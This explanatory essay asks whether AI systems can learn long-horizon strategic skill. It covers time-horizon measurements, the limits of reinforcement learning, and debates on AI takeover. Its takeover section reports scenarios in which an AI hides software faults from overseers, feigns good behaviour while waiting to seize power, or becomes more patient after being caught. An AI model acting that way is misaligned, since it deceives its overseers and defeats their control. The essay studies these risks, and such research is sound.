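# Can AI systems be trained in long-horizon strategic planning?

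## What is strategic skill, and how are AI systems trained?

Strategic skill is the ability to choose and revise actions over a long period to reach a goal while other agents respond and much information stays hidden. An agent is anything that acts toward a goal, such as a person, an army, a company or a computer program. Whether training can give AI systems this skill is mainly a question in AI safety, because an AI system that tried to gain power against human resistance would probably need a lot of it. Some people argue that the skill is slow to train because the outcomes of real strategies are late, rare and ambiguous.

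Most of the debate concerns large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. On its own, a language model only answers prompts. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls a harness. The harness passes the model's commands to outside tools such as a web browser, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle without a person directing each step. A model that works this way takes hundreds or thousands of actions in a row, so it makes sense to ask whether it can plan them well.

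### The parts of strategic skill

Suppose a firm wants to sell accounting software to small businesses in a country where two established companies hold most of the customers. The firm has money for about three years. The established companies will notice the newcomer and try to keep their customers.

The firm first has to forecast things it can barely influence, such as how many small businesses there will be in three years and whether the tax office will make electronic invoices compulsory. It also has to model other agents, which here means predicting how its two rivals will react to what it does. If the firm undercuts them by 30%, they may match the price, ignore it, or sign exclusive contracts with the accountants who recommend software to their clients. Their response depends partly on what they believe about the firm. A rival that thinks the newcomer is nearly out of money will hold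 out longer, so the firm has reason to hide its bank balance.

The firm must also decide how to allocate its resources. Money spent on programmers cannot be spent on sales staff, and money held in reserve wins no customers, though it may save the firm in the second year. Timing is a partly separate decision. The firm could launch a half-finished product before the new tax rules take effect, when businesses are looking for software, or a better one six months after most of them have chosen.

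The last part is changing course. Half a year after the launch, sales are poor. The price or the product may be wrong, or it may be too early to tell. The firm can decide sensibly whether to persist only if it made a forecast to compare the sales with and kept enough money to try something else.

A test can isolate one part of strategic skill, but in practice the parts depend on one another. A firm that predicted demand perfectly can still go bankrupt because it misread a rival. Good results on forecasting questions are therefore only weak evidence of overall strategic skill. Some parts are also easier to score than others. Evaluators can check a forecast about tax rules on a known date, but they can't know for certain whether a firm that launched a product in March should have waited until September, because they never see the alternative.

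### The proposal to watch for "strategically superhuman" agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that strategic skill, more than general intelligence, should serve as the warning threshold for dangerous AI. The usual milestones, such as "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", don't specify which abilities would let AI agents take control from humanity, so the post proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". Among humans, world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen have these skills.

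The post divides the capacity into three components. An agent must model and predict a broad domain of the world, especially people and groups. It needs social skills such as persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building. It must also plan and acquire resources robustly over years, adjusting as situations change. These components overlap heavily with the five parts above, but the post gives much more weight to social skill. In the accounting example, an agent with strong social skills could persuade the accountants as well as predict what they will recommend.

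According to the post, AI agents will not pose existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its control over its own future, until they reach the human level in strategy, but they probably will soon after. The post also claims that an AI system could be dangerous while remaining worse than people at many things. For example, an agent that cannot solve a Rubik's Cube with its own hands can pay or persuade someone who can.

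The definition requires action as well as reasoning. An AI system sealed inside a perfect simulation, with no effect on the outside world, has no strategic power in this sense, however well it reasons. An agent on somebody's laptop counts as strategically superhuman only if it commands enough resources to rival the most capable human groups. The definition accounts for one commenter's earlier objection that an agent with excellent strategy but very little money would not get far, particularly against people using their own AI tools. But this means it combines a skill, which training might improve, with a position in the world, which depends on what people let the agent own and do. Only the skill is directly relevant to the question of training.

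Another commenter pointed out that if AI assistants make people better strategists, an agent would have to beat those assisted people, and it might never do so. The author accepted this as possible in principle but did not put much hope in it, since AI agents could adopt many of the same improvements. In the post, the author also concedes that the milestone is as vague as the ones it would replace.

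It also notes in an aside that an AI system that improved itself very fast would have to learn about people almost entirely from records, without dealing with live humans during training. The author thought it possible but implausible that superhuman strategic ability can't be reached this way with realistic resources.

### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. It receives a passage from an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position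 t. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the correct next token.

Pretraining gives a model a great deal of knowledge about strategy from histories, memoirs, business cases and commentary on games. But the model learns to predict what people wrote, whether or not the plans they described worked. Pretraining gives a memoir that flatters a failed general the same weight as an honest one of the same length. Developers then usually train the model to follow instructions, again by imitation, using a smaller set of good example answers.

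Reinforcement learning works differently. It makes actions more likely when a higher score followed them. The model now serves as a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its next action, and each complete run from a starting state to a scored end is an episode. In one common and simple version, the model attempts the same programming problem sixteen times. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ. Say that four pass the tests and score 1, and twelve fail and score 0. The average is 0.25. Each successful attempt did better than average by 0.75, and each failure did worse by 0.25. The training procedure shifts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less so, in proportion to these differences:

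change in parameters ∝ Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(attemptᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score, π is the probability the policy gives that attempt, and ∇ marks the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. If all sixteen attempts fail or all sixteen succeed, every difference rᵢ − r̄ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so useful training problems are those the model solves some of the time.

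Training depends on having a score. A verifiable reward is a training score that a computer can calculate from a checkable outcome, such as a won game or a passed test. It is based on ground truth, a fact about whether an answer or action was right that does not depend on a judge's opinion. Once someone has written the tests, a computer can grade a million attempts, often in seconds each. A failed attempt harms nobody, and the developer can reset the problem and run it again. Human graders are slower and cost more, and a model trained on their opinions may learn to impress them rather than to be right.

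The accounting firm has both kinds of problem. Its programmers can test whether the software computes the right tax on a thousand sample returns, and a model could train on that test repeatedly. There is no such test for whether the firm should have approached farmers before restaurants.

A model trained with checkable rewards may find a way to pass the test without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. They have to look for it partly by hand, so automatic scoring still takes a little human work.

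Recent progress fits this account. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a speed-up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check automatically. Epoch AI cautioned that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is harder to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Success in entering a market is both ill-defined and slow to confirm.

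### Time horizon and feedback horizon

The best-known measure of how AI agents cope with long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve,

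p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)),

in which t is the human time for a task and p is the agent's chance of success. The constants a and b are fitted to the agent's results. The time horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half.

The number describes the difficulty of a task, though people often read it as how long an AI agent can run. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than humans. An agent also won't necessarily succeed half the time on every kind of task whose length matches its horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

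The feedback horizon is the number of decisions, or the time, between an action and the outcome that scores it. Rewriting the part of the accounting software that calculates sales tax might take a skilled programmer a day. An AI agent may finish it in an hour or two, and a test suite then scores the result in minutes, so even the agent's first action is scored within hours. The directors' decision to undercut their rivals by 30% takes only a ten-minute meeting, but its result appears after two or three years, when customers have renewed or left and rivals have responded. By then, a hundred other decisions have affected the same sales figures. Faster computers shorten the wait for feedback on the software but not on the pricing decision, because they don't make customers and rivals respond sooner.

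So a model can have a long time horizon without having trained on a slow outcome. The time horizon still captures part of strategic skill. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. To complete such a task, an agent has to divide its effort and change course, but it rarely has to deal with an opponent.

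### What METR found in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to longer and harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. This time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that it had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024.

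METR needed the harder tasks because models could already do nearly all of the old ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). She explained that the old set had few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. The new set has longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of its human times are also estimates.

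*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at one 40-hour work week could be anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours. The trend is therefore more certain than any single horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

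A larger gap separates the test tasks from ordinary work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge of a particular company, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios show that a time horizon on clean tasks can be badly misleading as a forecast for office work. They do not show an error in METR's measurements, because the horizons were extrapolated from other benchmark scores.

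The tasks in the November update that come closest to strategy are the few that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. The staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, and on another task models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, however, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is some evidence that judgment improves along with checkable skills, though it comes from very few tasks, judged by METR's own staff. The staff could also mark a design soon after a model produced it, whereas the directors of the accounting firm would have to wait to see how their customers responded.

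## Would an AI takeover need strategic skill that is slow to train?

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back. Some people expect this danger to arrive later than progress in programming suggests. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems could take over only by carrying out a long-term strategy against people who respond to it.
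2. AI systems become skilled at things that their training can score often and accurately.
3. Feedback on real strategies is late and scarce, and many other events affect the same outcomes.
4. Nothing else, such as games, simulations or practice on shorter tasks, makes up for the missing feedback.
5. So strategic skill will lag behind skills such as programming, and a takeover will have to wait for it.

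No AI takeover has happened, so we can judge whether one would need strategy only by reasoning about scenarios. If AI systems become skilled where they get good feedback, they should do much better at work that a computer can check than at open-ended work. Researchers compared the two in 2026. Experiments with delayed rewards and studies of how managers and forecasters learn show how poor feedback on strategy is. Possible substitutes for that feedback include self-play (training against copies of oneself), negotiation, simulated companies, wargames, real jobs, and planning with models that predict the results of actions.

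The conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, if strategic skill were hard to train but unnecessary for a takeover, AI systems would still lag in it, but the lag would not protect anyone from a takeover.

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that developers could build an AI system able to pursue strategies over years. But they doubt that it would have much advantage over people who use other AI systems as tools. Although they mention that training signals weaken over long horizons, they mainly argue that even a well-trained strategist would gain little from superior intelligence.

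Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with writing software or a scientific paper, winning a chess game, or choosing stocks for next week. A long-term goal, such as their example of raising a company's market value over a decade, requires planning over long periods and around many other agents, and nobody can assess the plan with confidence until someone has carried it out. The distinction depends more on how soon the work can be judged than on how long the product lasts. Designing a bridge is short-term work, even though the bridge has to stand for much longer than a decade, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it.

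One reader objected that scientists have long-term goals too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but its usefulness was not obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader added that many companies care mostly about the next quarter. So a person's job title is a poor guide to how long-term their goals are, although the distinction between short-term and long-term goals still makes sense.

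Barak and Edelman argue that AI systems can escape human control only if some powerful AI system has long-term goals and, in several key fields, no AI system is powerful without such goals. They include the second condition because people facing a hostile AI system would have AI tools of their own, for example to write code or find security holes. If tools with short-term goals are as powerful as the hostile system, people can keep up with it.

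Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI systems. In the first firm, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The executive can understand the reason and later check whether market share rose. They argue that an AI chief executive would improve on this arrangement only if it followed strategies too complicated to explain, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of an enormous number of possible replies. No simple measure would improve along the way, and the firm would benefit only if it kept following the plan. They doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI system so blindly.

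The accounting firm's directors would face the same choice. An adviser could propose a 30% price cut and say how many new customers to expect by June. An AI chief executive might tell the firm to lose money serving farmers for two years, for reasons no director could follow. If the directors gave up after one year, they would never find out whether the plan was good.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to the essay at length. He agreed that AI systems will probably have their greatest advantage in short, well-scoped decisions. He also shared the authors' doubts about an AI system that outwits humanity at "three-dimensional chess". But he thought they underestimated how much people would depend on AI systems for defense against other AI systems. If developers cannot give AI systems reliable goals, the defending systems may join the attackers. Christiano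 compared the humans to people who know nothing about software or logistics but have to oversee the senior engineers building Amazon. The human chief executive would still make the final decisions, but might not be able to tell whether the AI engineers were honest.

### Does intelligence help less with longer plans?

Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting. Over a few days, advanced models beat simple rules by a wide margin. Over longer periods the advantage shrinks, until the best forecast is close to the average for the season. A simple model of a chaotic system shows why. Suppose that a forecast starts with an error ε, that the error doubles every d days, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ. The forecast then remains useful for

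T = d · log₂(Δ / ε)

days. If the error doubles every two days, a forecaster whose first measurements are a thousand times more accurate gains only about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. Barak and Edelman do not claim that business and politics meet the formal definition of chaos. They expect the same pattern, though, because small differences can grow large and the people involved are hard to predict.

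But a strategist can adapt as events unfold instead of predicting everything in advance. The accounting firm cannot know what its rivals will charge in two years, but it can keep cash in reserve, check their prices every week and respond faster than they do. Slightly better decisions each week could add up to a large lead, much as a good poker player wins over thousands of hands without knowing the next card. Christiano also thinks that most long-range planning consists of short pieces of reasoning about a distant question. He is less sure that this is true of forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply, which may take longer and be harder to train.

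Barak and Edelman draw their evidence about people from the Swedish army's entrance tests, using research by Dal Bó and colleagues that compared the cognitive scores of men in different occupations. The average score for all men is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
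| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

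The executives and politicians earn more than the professionals in the last four rows but score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the average head of a large Swedish company scored higher than only about 80% of men.

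Christiano thought this comparison showed almost nothing about long-term planning. Competent chief executives are quite smart, even if few have the very highest scores. Cognitive abilities are only loosely related, so the best strategists need not score highest on an army test. Experience also matters a great deal, and companies choose their leaders imperfectly. He took executives' high pay and above-average scores as a sign that ability affects how well firms perform. The table gives some support for this view, since both scores and pay rise with firm size.

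Edelman conceded that this might be the weakest point in the essay. He added that even if smarter executives did better, AI tools might give a human executive the same benefit. The data also cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

### Can short tasks add up to a long strategy?

Christiano also doubts that AI systems need feedback on whole strategies. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he predicts that AI systems will train on smaller tasks with shorter feedback loops, then combine the resulting abilities in large technological projects, at first alongside many people and later with more automation. He doesn't argue for this at length, but in the discussion of the essay he pointed out that language models already know a fair amount about how events unfold over long periods,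 although they learned it by predicting the next word.

Barak expected something similar. He thought a self-driving car would eventually get from New York to Los Angeles by completing many short legs, rather than because developers had trained it on the whole trip and rewarded it only when it arrived. He concluded that people would be able to understand the progress at each step. Christiano mostly agreed, but worried that if an AI system already understood things that people did not, additional training on final results might quickly teach it to use that understanding.

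Large projects are easier to assemble from parts when nobody is working against them. A company can divide the design of a computer chip into thousands of pieces and test each one, and the chip does not change in response. The accounting firm cannot test its pricing and its sales plan separately, because its rivals' response depends on both. So Christiano's prediction is more convincing for technology than for a contest with people, but an AI system with much better technology might not need strategy to win that contest.

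### Could AI systems take over without much cunning?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers. He assumed that a developer builds an AI system that can do roughly the intellectual work a person can do at a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

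Karnofsky uses his calculation to argue that a takeover would not require superhuman intelligence. It doesn't show that bad strategists could succeed, because he assumes every copy has human-like planning ability. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred million of them would be less useful than a hundred million people with different experience.

Better technology could matter more than numbers. Holden Karnofsky said in a July 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that extra minds help some fields much more than others. A million more scientists would speed up a science considerably, but political campaigns already spend a great deal on persuasion and rarely change many votes. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation, and mention how hard it is to convince a dog to give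 up a bone. If they are right, AI systems may struggle to far surpass people in the social skills that *Not all capabilities will be created equal* treats as central to strategy. They could still do so in science and engineering, where speed and numbers count for more.

Christiano sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control if incredibly powerful AI systems with bad goals were running on a server farm. But he expects weaker systems to transform research before any system is that powerful, so people would not face it with today's technology. Barak and Edelman similarly assume that humans would have AI tools to defend themselves. Technical superiority would therefore replace strategy only if the attackers were far ahead of the defenders' tools, or if those tools helped the attackers instead.

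People might also give AI systems control without a fight. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagined a company that trains a model on many kinds of tasks, partly by human feedback, and then puts many copies to work on research. Technology advances so fast that people understand less and less of what the copies do and have less control over them. Eventually, seizing power serves the model's goals better than continuing to please its overseers. This scenario only partly supports the idea that a takeover needs little strategy, because Cotra assumes that training has made the model a creative planner with long-term goals and that the company chose tasks to encourage long-range planning.

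Her scenario also includes an unusual source of strategic feedback, which is being caught. She argues that penalising the model for a failed attempt to take control would probably make it more patient. Christiano described a milder case in which a company trains an AI programmer on how well its software seems to work in the first hour after release, and the model learns to hide faults. Staff discover this weeks later and penalise the model, so its training now depends on what happens over weeks. It may learn to stop hiding faults, or to hide them only in ways that nobody discovers later.

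Christiano guessed that there was roughly a 40% chance of a significant problem like this if developers kept using similar methods, and he stressed that the model would not need superhuman long-range planning. Edelman replied that hidden faults would hurt the companies that used the model. He expected people to discover some of the faults and become alarmed, because even a superhuman AI system would find it hard to cover up everything.

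In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky suggested that an AI system with bad goals might do best to behave well and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. Waiting takes little practice in strategy, because a system that waits does the good work its training rewards. Knowing when to stop waiting is harder, since the system could not practise that decision and a mistake would expose it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a newer model with different goals might replace the system before it acted. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the system a deadline, and expected AI systems at different companies to have trouble coordinating.

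How much strategy a takeover needs depends on what people have already handed over to AI systems. AI systems with little money and no control over important equipment would have to plan for years against people trying to stop them. If AI systems already wrote most software and ran most companies, they might need only to coordinate and choose when to act.

### Checkable and open-ended work in 2026

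Recent results support the premise that AI systems become more skilled at tasks where feedback is easier to get. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated that in March 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. This was about 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks, where the author had expected a factor of four. The post put the horizon on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work at between a third and half of that on METR's tasks. Together, these estimates imply that the models' horizon was 40 to 60 times as long on the easy-to-check tasks as on ordinary company work.

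An AI agent can write its own tests for a program and keep changing the program until it passes them. A failed test will usually reveal a bad decision. In two software projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They did much less on an AI research task to improve something already well optimised, making about as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and slightly more than a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding how much time to give each one, and put most of their effort into small adjustments.

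When a task is easy to check, developers can use the checks to train the model, and the agent can use them while working. Redwood Research found a large drop in performance on tasks that developers can score but agents cannot check for themselves. The further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check seemed much smaller. This makes it less likely that scored practice alone can teach strategy. An AI agent might practice by running a simulated company ten thousand times, but it would still have no test to show which of its decisions were wrong when it ran a real one.

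Judgment is improving too, but more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks. According to one explanation in the post, judgment comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and carries over poorly to other fields. The author guessed that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, strategic judgment would fall behind programming but keep improving.

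*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested judgment more directly. The researchers took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors, who reviewed the agents' papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

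Several of the failures involved strategic skill. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach again. They also left more than half of the money unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended accepting a paper and raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that lack of feedback was not the only problem and that the agents had not learned when to abandon a plan.

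The experiment covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own methods. One repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain them. The research tasks also differed from the strategy a takeover would require, because no opponent was trying to make the agents fail.

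Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the experiment with the two papers, which all three also worked on, so their essay adds little independent support. A single experiment also can't show that a gap is growing. Redwood Research's estimates suggest that easily checked software work pulled ahead faster than expected. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update also found models weaker at judgment than at coding. These results show a gap but don't settle whether open-ended work is falling further behind.

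Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI capabilities. They present this as a starting point for their new research organisation, without measuring it. If they are right, people will be slow to put AI systems in charge of companies and public services, and a system that waited to be given that control could wait a long time.

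## Why do delayed outcomes teach so little?

In reinforcement learning, the score at the end of an episode changes the probability of every decision that led to it. The training rule given earlier works on whole attempts and makes those that scored above average more likely. But an attempt is a series of decisions, so its probability is the product of theirs (and of the environment's responses, which training does not change). Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per decision:

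∇J = E[ Σₜ (R − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

This is the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise its average score, J. The decision at step t is aₜ, sₜ is the situation in which the agent made it, R is the final score, and b is a baseline, usually the average score of similar episodes. E is the average over all possible episodes, which developers estimate from a sample.

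The factor R − b is the same for every decision in an episode. If the accounting firm went bankrupt, training on that outcome would make every decision its directors made less likely, from the 30% price cut to a sensible choice of bank. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later outcome. The formula solves it only by averaging over many episodes, since good decisions turn up more often in the successful ones.

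Averaging works fairly well for short problems. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, contrasts school mathematics problems, which take 3 to 10 steps of reasoning, with software repair, which may take an agent more than 100 turns. Each turn consists of a response from the model and a reply from its environment. If the repair fails, a wrong command in the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct ones after it. Usually only a few turns matter much, such as the one in which the agent chooses how to look for a bug, and nobody can tell in advance which. In one set of experiments that Zhang describes, agents trained on final scores alone fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe behaviour.

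### When almost every episode fails

Barak and Edelman point to a more basic problem. If each step carries some chance of a dead end, the probability of reaching a useful score falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a chance q of a fatal error per step, an agent survives H steps with probability

(1 − q)^H.

At q = 2%, about 36% of 50-step episodes survive, but only about 1 in 24,000 episodes of 500 steps do. A developer who ran the longer task in groups of sixteen attempts would see about 1,500 groups fail completely for every group that contained a success. The model would learn nothing from the failed groups. Complete failure is also common on real problems. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gave a small language model 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection, and the model failed every attempt on more than half of them. Rewarding the model for more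 varied output made it more random but did not help it solve more of the hard problems.

Better sampling doesn't always fix this. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analysed a task in which an agent moves along a chain of states toward a single reward. Even an exact policy gradient, calculated without sampling, can shrink exponentially as the chain gets longer.

But halving the chance of a fatal error at each step, from 2% to 1%, raises the chance of surviving 500 steps from 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 150. A modest improvement on single steps can therefore make an untrainable long task trainable fairly suddenly. Also, most mistakes in business are not fatal. If the accounting firm spends too much on advertising, for example, it can cut costs elsewhere.

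But when an agent can recover from mistakes, the final outcome depends less on any one early decision. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, modelled this as a signal that shrinks by a factor η at each later step. Evidence about the decision at step t then fades as η^(H−t), and final outcomes alone can evaluate only decisions within about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end, where n is the number of episodes and Δ² measures how strong the signal was at first. In Emadi's example, a factory makes computer chips in 50 stages and tests only the finished wafers. With η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers, the limit is about 47 stages. Ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 more. The model suits decisions whose effects fade, but some strategic decisions have lasting effects. If a rival signs the country's accountants to exclusive contracts, the firm will notice for years.

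### Luck, scarcity and delay

Even when success is common, luck can hide the difference between a good strategy and a slightly better one. Suppose one strategy succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. The number of trials of each that an experimenter needs to tell them apart is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The answer is about 1,560 trials of each strategy, or 3,120 in all. If the difference were half as large, it would take four times as many.

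| One trial | 3,120 trials in sequence | 3,120 trials at once |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-second game | About 9 hours | 10 seconds |
| A one-week sales campaign | 60 years | 1 week |
| A company that runs for a year | 3,120 years | 1 year |

Reinforcement learning adjusts many decisions at once instead of testing each one this formally. It can benefit from samples too small to give statistically significant results, but the same luck still affects its scores.

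In the table, scarcity means a shortage of outcomes, and delay means the wait for each one. Running trials in parallel relieves scarcity, but 3,120 companies at $1 million each would cost about $3 billion. The companies would also have to sell to different customers to avoid interfering with each other, and if they all went through the same recession, the experiment would mainly show which strategy works in a recession. Emadi calculates that when outcomes have a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of parallel attempts would provide no more evidence about a strategy's average success than 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.05, thousands of companies would provide no more evidence than 20 unrelated ones.

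Running trials in parallel doesn't shorten the wait for results. A developer needs the results of one version of a strategy to produce the next, so learning happens in rounds. A ten-second game allows more than 8,000 rounds a day, but if each trial means running a company for a year, a decade allows only ten, however many companies run at once. The market may also have changed by the time the results arrive.

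### How much information does a score contain?

Long episodes also use a lot of computing power. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University compared how much a model can learn from each token in the two main kinds of training. He measured this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In pretraining, each token reveals at most 16 bits at first and about 3 bits later, when the model already predicts most text fairly well. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score reveals at most one bit, however long the episode. If an agent writes a million tokens before it gets a score, it learns at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord quotes a comment by Steve Newman that training on month-long projects would provide "one bit of learning per month".

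Even one bit is a maximum. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the score contains

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. This equals one when p is one half, but only about 0.0007 for the 500-step task above.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. He adds that scores for partial success can contain more than one bit, and that much of the information in pretraining is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas the result of a task is almost always relevant to it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the growing success of reinforcement learning "pretty mysterious" under Ord's kind of reasoning. Part of the explanation may be that a pretrained model can already do many things, so training only has to select among them. Picking one of a thousand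 approaches the model already has takes about ten bits.

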